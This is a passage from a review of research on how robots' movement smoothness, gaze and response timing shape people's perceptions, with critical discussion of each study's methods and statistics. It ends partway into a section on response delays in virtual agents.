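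Acceleration is how quickly speed changes, and jerk is how quickly acceleration changes. Stamping on a car's brake causes more jerk than pressing it gradually, even if the car stops in the same distance. A smooth movement has little jerk. To score a whole movement for smoothness, researchers square the jerk at each moment, so that positive and negative values can't cancel out, and add up the results from start to finish.

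For a reach of a given distance and duration, one path has the lowest possible score. Akinade, Barros and Vernon (2025), in *Biological Motion Aids Gestural Communication by Humanoid Social Robots*, set out how to find it. The hand starts and finishes at fixed positions, with no speed and no acceleration at either end. That makes six conditions, and they fix the six constants of a fifth-order polynomial:

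x(t) = x₀ + D(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵), where s = t/T

Here x₀ is the starting position, D is the distance, T is the duration and s is the fraction of that time that has passed. This minimum-jerk path closely matches how people reach when nothing disturbs them.

When a person reaches 40 cm in one second, the hand covers only about 4 cm in the first quarter of a second. It reaches 20 cm at the halfway point and about 36 cm after three-quarters of a second. Its speed follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks midway at 0.75 m/s, which is 1.875 times the average. A robot arm moving at a constant 0.4 m/s would arrive at the same moment, but it would already have moved 10 cm after a quarter of a second. Because no motor can reach full speed or stop instantly, a real arm attempting this movement jolts at both ends.

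Many robots use a trapezoidal profile, in which speed rises steadily, stays constant and then falls steadily. This keeps a robot's arm from jumping straight to full speed, but its acceleration still starts and stops abruptly.

People also slow down around tight bends. The two-thirds power law describes this as A = KC^(2/3), where A is how fast the direction of movement turns, C is the curvature of the path and K stays roughly constant over long stretches. Speed is therefore proportional to the cube root of the bend's radius, so a hand going round a bend with one-eighth of the radius moves half as fast. A robot that draws a perfect ellipse at constant speed breaks this law, although the finished drawing may look fine.

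Movement can be smooth without being humanlike in other ways. A human arm also has a particular arrangement of joints, and a person never repeats a swing exactly. Experiments on "natural" or "biological" movement vary different features, which explains some of their conflicting results.

### Watching one movement while making another

The earliest evidence came from the motor interference task, which James Kilner and colleagues used in 2003 to compare the effects of watching a person and watching a robotic arm. Participants' arm movements became less steady when they watched a person swing an arm at right angles to their own. The researchers found no such effect with the robot.

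That robot moved at a constant speed, but it also looked nothing like a person. Later researchers used a humanoid robot and found interference when it replayed a recorded human movement, but not when it moved at a constant speed. This suggested that the speed profile caused the interference. But recorded human swings also vary slightly from one to the next, and that variation could have caused it.

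Aleksandra Kupferberg and colleagues separated these two explanations in *Biological movement increases acceptance of humanoid robots as human partners* (2011). They gave a humanoid robot a bell-shaped (minimum-jerk) speed profile but made its path identical on every swing. Participants' own movements still became less steady when the robot moved at right angles to them, as they did with a human. The speed profile was therefore enough to produce the effect, at least on a robot with a head and two arms.

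Kupferberg, Huber and colleagues (2012), in *Moving Just Like You*, then asked whether humanlike movement would be enough on a bare industrial arm. They showed 22 students videos of a man and of a bare arm, the same type as the humanoid's, mounted on a workbench. They painted the man's hand silver to look more like the robot's gripper. The students swung their right arm about 50 cm each way, in time with the video, for 30 seconds per condition.

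The man's movements interfered with the students' own, but the industrial arm's did not (p = 0.26), even though the arm moved with a minimum-jerk profile. The researchers suspected this was because the arm, standing on the bench, bent at its joints in ways that a human arm does not. They rotated the video by 90 degrees, which made the joints line up more like a person's shoulder and elbow, and rescaled it so that the gripper still travelled the same distance. When ten of the students watched this version, the arm's movements did interfere with their own (p = 0.029).

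Kupferberg and colleagues conclude that interference requires both a humanlike arrangement of joints and a speed profile at least close to a human one. The robot in the 2003 study may therefore have failed to cause interference because of its joints as well as its constant speed. The rotated video is a good test because turning a picture on its side seems unlikely to persuade anyone that a metal arm is a social being.

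The evidence that the joints matter is still limited. Only ten people saw the rotated arm, and the researchers do not report comparing it directly with the upright one. Finding a reliable effect in one condition but not the other does not establish that the two conditions differ.

The measure of unsteadiness also needs care. The researchers found that the man's movements made students' swings tilt away from the line they were supposed to follow and vary more in direction, but did not make individual swings more curved. If the arm on the screen is slightly off the vertical, someone who copies it faithfully will seem less steady, so the researchers recommend careful alignment in future experiments.

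These results are not evidence that the students attributed a mind to the arm, because Kupferberg and colleagues did not ask them what they thought it wanted, noticed or felt.

Observers can also use humanlike movement to judge something other than a mind, such as an object's weight. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions* describes an experiment in which people watched either a person or the humanoid iCub lift an object that always looked the same but weighed between 100 and 400 grams. When iCub's movement changed with the weight as a person's does, observers judged the weight as accurately from the robot as from the person. They could have done this while thinking of iCub as a machine.

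### Tic-tac-toe with Baxter

In *Effects of form and motion on judgments of social robots' animacy*, Castro-González, Admoni and Scassellati (2016) tested whether movement changes what people think of a robot. They had people play ten games of tic-tac-toe against Baxter, an industrial robot with two arms, a torso and a head, and asked them about it. For some participants, a curtain hid everything except the left arm. The arm either followed a shallow arc to its target or reached it in a series of short moves at right angles to one another. A hidden operator started each game and signalled when the participant's turn was over, while software chose the robot's moves and controlled its arm.

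Baxter also cheated once, by placing its tile on top of one of the participant's to complete a row. The researchers included this because earlier work had found that cheating made a robot seem more lifelike, and they worried that everyone would otherwise give Baxter the lowest possible animacy score.

The researchers recruited 56 people but excluded 14, mostly because of technical problems. Of the other 42, eight played against an arm that moved indirectly and never cheated, as a check on the cheating manipulation. The main comparison therefore used 34 people in four groups of seven to nine. Participants rated Baxter on seven-point scales.

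| Rating | Smooth path | Indirect path | With the whole body visible | With only the arm visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 4.88 | 3.73 | Smooth higher | Smooth higher |
| Animacy | 3.55 | 2.76 | 3.71 smooth, 2.27 indirect | No difference |
| Unpleasantness | 2.20 | 1.61 | 2.67 smooth, 1.47 indirect | No difference |
| Trustworthiness | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

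Movement had its clearest effect on likeability (p = 0.002). Smooth movement raised animacy only when people could see the humanlike body, and it also made that body more disturbing. Movement did not affect trust, but the arm that cheated scored 2.32 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.50 for the arm that played fair.

The animacy result is less certain than it looks. The test of whether the effect of movement depended on the body narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052), and groups this small give unstable averages. Oddly, a lone arm moving indirectly scored 3.40, well above the whole robot moving the same way. Smooth movement may therefore have mainly kept a humanlike body from disappointing people, rather than making a machine seem more alive. The animacy scale also combined ratings of how lifelike Baxter was with ratings of how natural the interaction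 was and how much control participants felt they had.

The word "smooth" is misleading here too. In both conditions, the arm sped up and slowed down gently within each segment of its path. The arm took a different route in each condition, and the arc was also more direct and quicker. The infant experiments showed that an efficient path is a cue to a goal. Castro-González and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have responded to the directness of the arc instead of its shape.

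The researchers offer several explanations for the unpleasantness. Baxter stood 1.77 metres tall on its stand and weighed 138 kg, so a faster arm on a fully visible body may have felt like a physical threat. The scale measured this sense of threat with items such as "menacing" and "dangerous". Even the highest average, 2.67 out of 7, is well below the midpoint, so most people were not very disturbed. People can also both like a robot more and find it more unsettling, and the researchers suggest that the smooth robot was more stimulating than the plodding one.

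### When the body and the movement disagree

Castro-González and colleagues also considered the uncanny valley. In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people feel more affinity for robots as they become more humanlike, but that affinity falls sharply when a robot looks almost human. Mori also expected movement to strengthen the reaction. *Persistence of the uncanny valley* notes that the idea has become very popular despite relatively little evidence for it.

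According to the mismatch account, the unease comes from a failed prediction. The observer's brain uses a body's appearance to predict how it will move. An android, a robot built to look like a person, is expected to move like one, so it feels wrong when it moves mechanically. A robot with exposed metal limbs can make the same movement without causing unease, because observers expect it to move that way. The account should also apply to people, and *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* gives the example of a street performer, painted gold, who moves like a robot.

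Saygin, Chaminade and colleagues (2012), in *The thing that should not be*, used brain imaging to look for such an error. Participants watched videos of body movements by a woman, by an android modelled on a human, and by the same android with its covering removed to show the machinery. The android and the exposed robot moved in the same mechanical way. The researchers used repetition suppression, a method that relies on a brain region usually responding less to something it has just processed. The size of the drop indicates what the region is sensitive to.

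In the brain areas that process other people's actions, the drop was similar for the woman and the exposed robot but larger for the android, especially in part of the parietal cortex. Only the android's appearance and movement did not match, so Saygin and colleagues suggest that the response reflects a prediction error. Neither mechanical movement nor human appearance alone can explain the larger drop, because the exposed robot moved in the same way as the android and the woman also looked human.

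This evidence suggests, but does not show, that mismatch causes unease. A distinctive brain response could accompany surprise or closer attention instead. The experiment also included no machine that moved like a human, so it tested a mismatch in only one direction. Prediction errors may not be unique to androids. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* reports that early visual areas respond more strongly to the actions of ordinary robots than to those of people, and also interprets this as a prediction error. Saygin later co-wrote *Uncanny valley as a window into predictive processing in the social brain* (Urgen, Kutas and Saygin, 2018), which states that nobody had yet tested the explanation directly and offers electrical recordings of brain activity as support.

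The Baxter results fit the account poorly. People found the whole robot least unpleasant when its arm moved indirectly, but if a humanlike body creates an expectation of humanlike movement, they should have found it most unpleasant then. Surprise at seeing a machine-like robot move smoothly doesn't explain the results well either, because a lone industrial arm looks even more like a machine, and smooth movement did not make it any more unpleasant. Size and speed explain the ratings at least as well as expectations about movement do.

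### Changing only the speed profile

A test of smoothness alone has to keep the robot's route and total time the same and change only how it speeds up and slows down. Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues (2019), in *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving*, tried this in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for research. They borrowed the film animation principle of slow in, slow out, in which a character starts gently, reaches top speed and eases to a stop. They compared this with the usual robot profile, in which speed rises and falls at a constant rate.

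Thirty-eight people aged 18 to 80 helped a wheeled robot named Fetch tidy up. The robot drove up to the participant with a basket, the participant put a cup in it, and the robot went on to collect another cup from someone on the couch. Each participant did this four times, twice with each profile, and filled in the Godspeed questionnaire every time. The researchers had told participants the study was about handing over objects so they wouldn't focus on the movement.

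The slow in, slow out profile made no reliable difference to ratings on any of the five scales. Average animacy was 2.87 out of 5 with the profile and 2.88 without it, and average anthropomorphism was 2.83 with it and 2.84 without it.

The experiment may have been a weak test of slow in, slow out. Fetch's momentum softened the ordinary profile, so the two profiles differed less than intended, and the robot turned and lifted its torso the same way in both conditions. Its navigation software also got stuck more often with slow in, slow out (17 of 76 rounds) than without it (4 of 76). Each time, the robot rotated on the spot to reset itself, which many participants noticed. Still, the result is a useful warning to designers, because a home robot will also have momentum, navigation faults and owners who are busy with something else.

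Akinade and colleagues found a much larger effect with the humanoid Pepper. Seventeen graduate students in Rwanda watched it point at something twice, once with a trapezoidal profile and once with a minimum-jerk one, in random order. Both gestures took the same time. On seven-point scales, average warmth ratings were higher with minimum jerk (5.38 versus 4.14), and average discomfort ratings were lower (2.59 versus 3.64).

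The warmth score partly measures whether people noticed the change, because it includes ratings of how natural and fluid the movement was. The rise in perceived friendliness, from 4.12 to 5.48, is therefore more informative than the overall score. The two main results also overlap. The averages for naturalness in the warmth score (3.06 and 5.03) and unnaturalness in the discomfort score (4.94 and 2.97) mirror each other around the midpoint and have identical spreads, which suggests that the same answers were used in both scores and reversed in one. None of the questions asked whether Pepper could think, intend or feel.

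Several differences could explain why Pepper's movement mattered and Fetch's did not. The students only had to watch, and they saw the two gestures one after the other. A pointing arm may also show its speed profile more clearly than a base rolling across a floor. The two results are also compatible because the researchers asked different questions, and people could find a smoothly moving robot friendlier without finding it more alive.

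Hostettler (2024), in *The Influence Of Demographic Variation On The Perception Of Industrial Robot Movements*, showed 930 people paired videos of an industrial arm. Most preferred its smooth movement to its nervous one, whatever their age, gender or experience with robots. Participants only had to say which they preferred, so the study didn't measure whether smoothness made the arm seem to have a mind.

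### Looking alive without being smooth

A robot can also look more alive when its body expands and contracts. In *MOFU*, Mogi, Saito and Nakata (2025) built a fluffy ball on wheels that swells from 21 to 28 cm and shrinks again, a little like an animal breathing. In an online study, 498 people each watched one 20-second video of the robot and rated its animacy on the Godspeed scale.

When the robot stayed in one place, swelling and shrinking made it seem more alive than keeping still or rotating did. Swelling and shrinking also made a travelling robot seem more alive, raising its average rating from 2.62 to 3.16 out of 5. That comparison had only 81 participants, fewer than planned, but the difference was clear (p = 0.001). Showing two robots instead of one had no reliable effect.

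In the stationary clips, the motor followed a triangular wave, running at a steady rate and then reversing abruptly, the opposite of a minimum-jerk profile. Mogi and colleagues did not compare smooth with abrupt swelling, so smoother motion might have raised the ratings further. But the clips show that a robot can seem more animate without a gentle speed profile. Change in the shape or volume of a body may be a stronger cue, perhaps because it resembles breathing. The fur may also have helped, and every participant saw it.

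### From smooth movement to intentions

Bossema, Saunders and Ben Allouch, in *Effects of Robot Body Movements on the Adoption of the Intentional Stance*, came closest to asking whether the way a robot moves makes it seem to have a mind. They hid a robotic arm inside a flexible tube, so it looked like a plain pillar with no head or face. In one version, it moved in straight lines at even speeds, with abrupt changes. In the other, which they called expressive, it moved along curves at varying speeds, with gradual changes.

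The researchers also varied what the pillar did. In one video, it faced three blue bricks and a yellow one, and turned either to the yellow brick, as people would expect, or to the blue ones. Each of 108 participants watched three videos and moved a slider between two explanations, such as "The robot inspects yellow objects" and "The robot prefers looking at yellow". The researchers averaged each person's answers and counted an average of 50 or more as taking the intentional stance.

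Seventy-seven people favoured mechanical explanations and 31 favoured mental ones. Ten of the 31, the largest group, had seen expressive movement combined with surprising behaviour. But when the pillar behaved as expected, expressive movement went with the fewest mental explanations, and neither movement nor behaviour had a statistically reliable effect overall. Bossema and colleagues still conclude that expressive movement increases the attribution of intentions when behaviour is surprising, but their data support this only as a hypothesis worth testing.

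Expressive movement did raise ratings of anthropomorphism (p = 0.046), but the Godspeed scale used for these ratings partly measures how elegantly a robot moves, so a small increase was almost guaranteed. The test could also have missed a real effect on the intentional stance, because turning a sliding scale into a yes-or-no result discards information, and the two explanations were sometimes barely different, since "inspects" already implies a purpose.

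How a robot moves can also affect the character people see in it. In *From Vocal Prosody to Movement Prosody, from HRI to Understanding Humans*, Scales, Aubergé and Aycard (2023) filmed a mobile robot driving smoothly, in small increments or with a stutter. They had 42 people rate the videos online and another 65 choose between pairs of adjectives. How the robot drove affected whether people called it confident or doubtful, sturdy or frail, and, less strongly, tender or insensitive. Each person judged many videos and the researchers pooled all the answers, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. People who called the robot "tender" may also have been describing how it moved rather than attributing a mind to it.

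The best-supported effect of smoothness is on how much people like a robot and how natural and friendly it seems. A minimum-jerk profile can also produce motor interference, provided that the robot's joints are arranged enough like a person's. The evidence on animacy is mixed. A smoother route made Baxter seem more animate when its whole body was visible, but a smoother speed profile had no such effect for Fetch. None of these studies showed that smoothness alone makes people more likely to explain a robot's behaviour by beliefs and desires, and the one experiment that tested its effect on trust found none. The experiments also didn't ask people whether a smoothly moving robot could feel pain, fear or pleasure, so they provide no evidence that smoothness makes a robot seem more able to feel.

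## Gaze

Where a robot turns its eyes gives people a much stronger impression of what it has noticed than how smoothly it moves its arm. People normally look *at* something, so a robot that turns its eyes towards a cup can appear to know that the cup is there, and perhaps to want it.

In many experiments, "gaze" means a turn of the whole head. NAO, Pepper and Robovie, three humanoids common in this research, cannot move their eyes independently of their heads, although iCub can. The word also covers four different things, each with different implications for whether people attribute a mind to the robot.

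### Eye contact, following and reference

When a robot makes eye contact, the person facing it may think it has noticed them and is about to speak to them. The person is then attributing perception and attention to the robot, but not much else. Even a portrait can seem to look back at its viewer.

A robot can also follow a person's gaze. If someone glances at a mug and the robot then turns to the mug, an observer might conclude that the robot keeps track of other people's attention, which is a more complex ability than noticing a face. But gaze following is also contingent on what the person does, so the robot may seem more like an agent simply because it responded.

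A person can follow the robot's gaze without forming any opinion about its mind, just as they can follow an arrow.

Finally, a person may take the robot's gaze to be about an object, which psychologists call treating the gaze as referential. If the robot looks at a mug, for example, the person thinks it has seen the mug and may expect it to pick the mug up or name it. This comes closest to the intentional stance because it attributes a mental state with a particular content to the robot, though it doesn't imply that the robot has experiences.

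### Inside a gaze-cueing trial

Most experiments with adults measure how much people follow a robot's gaze. *I See What You Mean* (Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues, 2012) used photographs of a woman and of a humanoid robot called EDDIE. Each trial began with a cross in the middle of the screen. A second later, a face appeared, looking straight ahead. After another 0.7 to 1 seconds, its eyes shifted left or right, or stayed still. In the first experiment, the letter F or T appeared on one side half a second later, and the participant pressed a key to identify it as quickly as possible.

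The direction of the eyes did not predict where the letter would appear, so participants gained nothing by following it. Responses took about 450 milliseconds. The cueing effect, which is how much faster participants responded when the letter appeared on the side the eyes looked toward than on the opposite side, never exceeded 15 milliseconds.

Wiese and colleagues kept the photographs the same and changed what they told people about them.

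| What the researchers told participants | Participants analysed | Cueing by the woman's face | Cueing by the robot's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would see a human and a robot | 23 | 14 ms | 5 ms |
| They would see a human and a robot whose eyes a human controlled | 23 | 14 ms | 15 ms |
| They would see a humanlike mannequin and a robot | 24 | 4 ms | 4 ms |

The robot's face cued attention about three times as strongly when people believed a human controlled its eyes. The woman's face lost most of its effect when people believed she was a mannequin. The pictures did not change, so the instructions must have caused these differences.

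Wiese and colleagues conclude that people follow gaze more when they take the intentional stance towards the gazer. But the participants who followed the robot's gaze most could have attributed a mind to the person controlling the robot rather than to the robot itself. They may also have thought a person's glances more worth following than a machine's, even though neither helped them find the letter.

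Some cueing remained when people believed they were looking at a mannequin or an ordinary robot. Wiese and colleagues take this to be a weak reflex that operates whatever the observer believes. A change in cueing when only the observer's beliefs change is therefore better evidence of mind attribution than cueing alone.

### Blocking the robot's view

If people follow a robot's gaze partly because they think it can see, they should follow it less when something blocks its view. Morillo-Mendez, Stower and colleagues tested this in *Can the robot “see” what I see?* (2023), using a physical NAO, a small humanoid robot, placed between two upright screens. NAO's eyes flashed to attract the participant's attention, then its head turned 35 degrees to one side. A letter appeared on one of the screens 270 milliseconds after the head started to move. For half of the session, barriers between the robot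 and the screens blocked NAO's view of the letters but not the participant's.

Among the 46 people whose data the researchers analysed, the median cueing effect was 13 milliseconds with a clear line of sight and 9 milliseconds with the barriers in place. The effect was reliable in both conditions, and so was the difference between them (p = 0.03).

This evidence is more direct than the evidence from the instructions, because participants had no human operator to think about. It suggests that they took some account of what NAO could see. However, the barrier also put another object between the robot's head and the letter, which might slow a shift of attention whatever participants believed about the robot's sight. The researchers didn't ask them what they thought NAO could see. Most participants were also used to robots, and 63 per cent had seen a NAO before.

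Morillo-Mendez and colleagues cite conflicting experiments with human gazers, in which blocking the gazer's view weakened cueing, abolished it or made no difference. They favour an explanation by Geoff Cole and colleagues that looking where others look is a learned habit that starts automatically. Knowing that the other person can't see the target may then weaken the habit, especially when the direction of gaze is ambiguous. NAO's gaze is somewhat ambiguous because its eyes don't move in its head. This would explain why the barriers reduced cueing but didn't eliminate it.

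These experiments show that where a robot looks gives people a reason to think it perceives or wants something, and that their existing beliefs about its perception change how far they follow its gaze. A researcher who finds that people readily follow a robot's gaze therefore cannot assume that its eye movements created the impression of a mind, because participants may already have had that impression. Since users' beliefs differ, the same head turn may guide one user's attention better than another's.

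### When the robot follows or looks back

In *Robot Faces that Follow Gaze Facilitate Attentional Engagement and Increase Their Likeability*, Willemse and colleagues (2018) let the person lead instead. Participants looked at whichever of two pictured objects they preferred, while an image of iCub's face appeared between them. iCub then looked at the same object on 80 per cent of trials in one condition, and at the opposite object on 80 per cent of trials in the other.

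When iCub usually followed participants' gaze, they looked back at its face sooner, liked it more and rated it as more humanlike. *In natural interaction with embodied robots, we prefer it when they follow our gaze* reports a similar preference with a physical iCub.

In the 2018 study, however, whether iCub had followed people's gaze had little effect on how strongly its own gaze later cued their attention. People may form a better opinion of a robot that follows their gaze without becoming more inclined to follow its gaze. The comparison also doesn't show that they thought iCub understood their attention, because they may just have been annoyed when it kept looking at the wrong object.

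Eye contact with a robot can slow people's decisions. In *Mutual gaze with a robot affects human neural activity and delays decision-making processes*, Belkaid and colleagues (2021) recorded electrical activity from people's brains while they played a strategic game against iCub. Before each decision, iCub either looked at the player or looked away. Players took longer to decide after eye contact. A model of their decisions suggested that they waited for more evidence before choosing.

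The delay shows that a robot's eye contact affects people even when they have something else to do, but not that eye contact led them to attribute a mind to iCub. Players reasoned about the robot's likely moves in both conditions, and eye contact may simply have distracted them.

People's beliefs about the robot may also change the effect of its eye contact. In earlier experiments, iCub's gaze cued participants' attention only if the robot had first looked them in the eye. In *Adopting the Intentional Stance Affects Social Attention* (Marchesi, Kompatsiari and colleagues, 2025), participants first shared an experience with iCub that was meant to encourage the intentional stance. Afterwards, iCub's gaze cued their attention whether the robot had met their eyes or avoided them.

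The researchers suggest that once people saw iCub as an intentional agent, they took even its avoidance as a deliberate signal. This is plausible because people do read meaning into someone's refusal to look at them. But the conclusion depends on a comparison with earlier experiments, which may have differed in other ways. The result is also open to interpretation. The preprint was titled *Adopting the intentional stance interferes with social attention*, and the published version replaced "interferes with" with "affects".

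### Looking as a request

Eye contact may matter most in combination with other glances. Someone who looks at the salt, then at a companion, then at the salt again has asked for it without speaking. In *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent*, Caruana, Hechler and colleagues (2025) tested which gaze sequences people take as requests when made by an animated human and by an animated robot modelled on iCub.

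Participants played a game in which the figure on the screen needed one of three blocks. Sometimes it could get the block itself, and sometimes it needed the participant's help. The figure opened its eyes and looked in three directions, one after another. The participant then gave it a block or nothing. The researchers analysed data from 137 people, who played with both a human figure and a robot figure.

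| Where the figure looked, in order | Gave a block to the human | Gave a block to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Three different blocks | 25.8% | 27.8% |
| Participant, block, different block | 41.3% | 41.9% |
| Block, different block, participant | 56.0% | 57.4% |
| Block, participant, different block | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Participant, block, participant | 89.8% | 89.0% |
| Block, participant, same block | 95.8% | 96.0% |

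Caruana and colleagues found that people gave a block most often, and most quickly, when the figure looked at the same block before and after making eye contact once. They had expected two instances of eye contact to be the clearest request. They conclude that the order of the glances matters more than how often or how recently the figure made eye contact.

In the two sequences that people took as requests about nine times out of ten or more, the figure looked at only one block, while in the other four it looked at two or three. Singling out one block may therefore explain much of the difference, and the experiment cannot rule this out because it had no sequence in which the figure looked repeatedly at one block without making eye contact. Order must still matter to some extent, because people took the robot's three sequences with two blocks and one instance of eye contact as requests at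 rates ranging from about 42 to 64 per cent.

The results were almost identical for the human and the robot, and a statistical test gave strong evidence that it made no difference which one people saw. People therefore treated the robot's gaze as referential, at least for the purposes of the game, even though they rated the robot as less animate and less humanlike than the human. But people had already been told in the instructions that their partner would sometimes need help, so they only had to work out when, without deciding whether a robot could want a block at all.

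*Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* reports six experiments in which adults were faster to infer the mental content of humans than of robots, including what the agent was looking at and what it was going to do. Slower inferences are not necessarily less accurate, so people may reach the same conclusions about a robot but take longer.

### What infants and preschoolers take from a robot's gaze

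Very young children seem to follow a robot's gaze before they treat that gaze as referring to anything. In *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020) showed six-second videos to 32 infants. Half the infants saw a woman and half saw Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. The woman or robot looked either at the camera or down at the table, turned towards a cup or an empty part of the table, and then knocked the cup off the table with one arm.

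Eye contact drew the infants' attention to the face in both groups. When the woman's arm began to move, infants looked at the cup about 0.4 seconds sooner if she had turned towards it than if she had turned away, as if they had used her gaze to predict what she would do. The direction of the robot's turn made no reliable difference.

Manzi and colleagues suggest that infants of this age recognise a robot as a possible partner but do not yet attribute agency to it. The second claim is too strong, because infants treat even furry objects as agents in the right circumstances. It is safer to conclude that these infants did not use Robovie's head turn to predict its action. They had probably seen thousands of people look at things before reaching for them, and few if any robots do the same.

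Okumura and colleagues found a similar division in 2013. According to Manzi and colleagues, 12-month-olds followed a robot's gaze about as well as a person's but learned more about an object when a person had looked at it. *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze* (Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in word learning. In a 2009 study by O'Connell and colleagues, infants followed a humanoid robot's gaze towards an object but did not connect the object with a new word.

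The 2026 study tested older children, who could answer questions. Fifty-eight Italian children aged three to five each watched three videos of a young woman and three of the robot Robovie. In each video, the woman or robot looked into the camera for four seconds and then at one of two objects for six. The experimenter asked which object the woman or robot liked, and which one the child liked.

On average, the children chose the object that the woman had looked at for 1.95 out of three videos, compared with 1.53 for the robot and 1.5 expected from guessing. The difference between the woman and the robot was reliable but modest (p = 0.043). Neither gazer reliably affected which object the children themselves liked. Adults who did the same task in an earlier study worked out the preferences of both the woman and the robot.

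Manzi and colleagues explain the result by saying that the children attributed mental states to the robot less than to the human. Their questionnaire only partly supports this. On a scale from 0 to 2, the children's ratings for thoughts and positive emotions were almost the same, averaging 1.38 for the robot and 1.43 for the human. The largest gap was for senses such as sight, which averaged 1.14 for the robot and 1.53 for the human. Perhaps the children doubted that Robovie could see the objects, rather than that it could like them. The study did not test this, and attributing senses to the robot did not reliably predict a child's answers about it.

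These results need not conflict with the experiments in which infants followed a robot's gaze after seeing it interact with an adult, because the tasks tested different responses. An infant can look where a robot turns without expecting the robot to act on the object there, learning the object's name or concluding that the robot likes the object. Meltzoff and colleagues' robot was also in the same room as the infant, while Manzi and colleagues used videos of Robovie in both studies, and Robovie interacted with nobody.

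The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so we cannot tell from them which difference matters most. There is some reason to suspect the lack of interaction. Manzi and colleagues cite work in which infants copied a robot's actions only if the robot had first made eye contact with an adult, and other work in which preschoolers used a robot's gaze and body orientation to learn words during an interactive lesson. A head turn alone seems to be a weak cue for young children, but it may become more useful when the robot also speaks or responds to them.

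### Repetition and age

Most gaze experiments are short, but a robot at home or at work would repeat the same movements for months. Abubshait and Wykowska (2020) studied longer sessions in *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting*. People sat opposite a physical iCub for 96, 176 or 256 gaze-cueing trials. They completed half of the InStance questionnaire beforehand and the other half afterwards.

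| Number of trials | Average cueing effect | Average change in InStance score (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 7.7 ms | +0.57 |
| 176 | 12.6 ms | +0.58 |
| 256 | 15.3 ms | +0.08 |

Cueing tended to be stronger in the longer sessions, but the increase in attributed intention had nearly disappeared in the longest. Abubshait and Wykowska suggest that people lose interest in explaining a robot's behaviour once it becomes predictable. If so, people could increasingly follow a robot's gaze out of habit while becoming less likely to think of the robot as an agent. That would be another reason not to substitute gaze cueing for asking people what they think.

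The evidence is weak, though. The researchers had planned to test 63 people, but pandemic lockdowns stopped them after 27, and they analysed data from 26. With eight or nine people in each group, one or two unusual participants could produce the whole pattern. The researchers estimated only a 30 per cent chance of a true difference in attributed intention between the shortest and longest sessions.

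Age could also matter, because people follow human gaze less as they get older. *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Eye-Gaze from a Social Robot* (Morillo-Mendez, Schrooten and Mozos, 2021) describes an online task in which participants watched a video of Pepper naming the ingredients of a sandwich and clicked on each one. Pepper always looked at the camera in one condition and turned its head towards the right ingredient in the other. The analysis covered 276 people, 150 of them aged 65 or over.

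The head turn cut the average time to find an ingredient from about 2.6 to 2.2 seconds. This gain is many times larger than any gaze-cueing effect, but Pepper's gaze was always correct here, so people had good reason to use it. Older participants gained about as much as younger ones, but the "younger" group had an average age of 53, which makes the comparison less informative.

Age had more effect on opinions of the robot. When Pepper turned its head, younger participants rated it 0.27 points higher for anthropomorphism, and older participants 0.08 points higher. The head turn also reduced discomfort, but only in the younger group. Older people may be less sensitive to a robot's gaze as a social cue, or they may not have noticed it. Just over half of them reported no difference between the two versions of Pepper, compared with 30 per cent of the younger group. Among participants of any age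 who noticed no difference, the head turn did not reliably improve speed or change ratings. It seems that people had to be aware of Pepper's gaze to benefit from it, whereas the faster and smaller shifts of attention in a cueing task do not require awareness.

### Gaze learned from people

Pepper turned its head according to a script, as most robots in these experiments did. For *Eye, Robot*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on recordings of how people move their heads, eyes and eyelids, and used it to control a soft-skinned robot face with eleven movable joints. One AI system takes an instruction such as "Notice the man in the white shirt" and picks out the target in the camera image, and a faster system tracks it. The trained model then calculates how the neck and eyes should move together to look at the target, and when the robot should blink.

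The researchers compared two-second stretches of this movement with recordings of a person. The model's typical error was a little under one degree per joint, versus nearly eight degrees for the best fixed-rule controller. These figures overstate how much the model had to predict, because every controller received the correct eye directions in advance, and the eyes accounted for four of the seven joints in the score.

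Nobody has yet asked observers whether the learned movement looks more natural or makes the robot seem more attentive. There is reason to expect that they would notice it, since *At first sight* (Ghiglino, Willemse and colleagues, 2020) found that subtle changes to a robot's eye movements affected how humanlike people thought it was. Hu and colleagues list unwarranted trust as something to study before wider use. Such trust might arise because the system that makes the eyes move like a person's is separate from the one that chooses what to look at, so if the robot picks the wrong man in a white shirt, it will turn to him just as convincingly.

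## Response time, variability and pace

When someone asks a robot for a cup, they can notice at least four things about its timing. The robot may respond quickly or after a delay. If they ask repeatedly, its response time may stay the same or vary. It may carry out the whole action at a human pace, or much faster or slower. It may also pause partway, perhaps just before its hand closes on the cup.

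A robot can be humanlike in its response time, variability or pace without being humanlike in all three. For example, one that always waits exactly 0.8 seconds before responding may be about as quick as a person but without a person's variation. Timing is separate from contingency, because a late reply can still depend on what someone said. It is also separate from a movement's speed profile, because a slow reach and a fast one can both follow a minimum-jerk curve.

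### Waiting for an answer

In conversation, people usually leave less than a second between one speaker's turn and the next. Talking machines tend to be slower, because they have to transcribe the question, work out an answer and turn it into speech. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) built virtual characters that ran on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and took about 1.5 seconds to reply. The researchers made some of the characters take 4 or 6.5 seconds instead.

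Fifty-four people talked freely in virtual reality with nine characters, including a shop clerk, a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer. When nothing filled the silence before a reply, people found the characters that took longest to reply less engaging and less competent than the quickest ones, felt more uncomfortable with them, and were less willing to talk to them again.

| Delay before the character answered | People who liked this character most | People who liked this character least |
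|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 31 | 9 |
| 4 seconds | 12 | 12 |
| 6.5 seconds | 11 | 33 |

The researchers rotated the delays among the characters, so a particularly charming clerk could not have produced this pattern.

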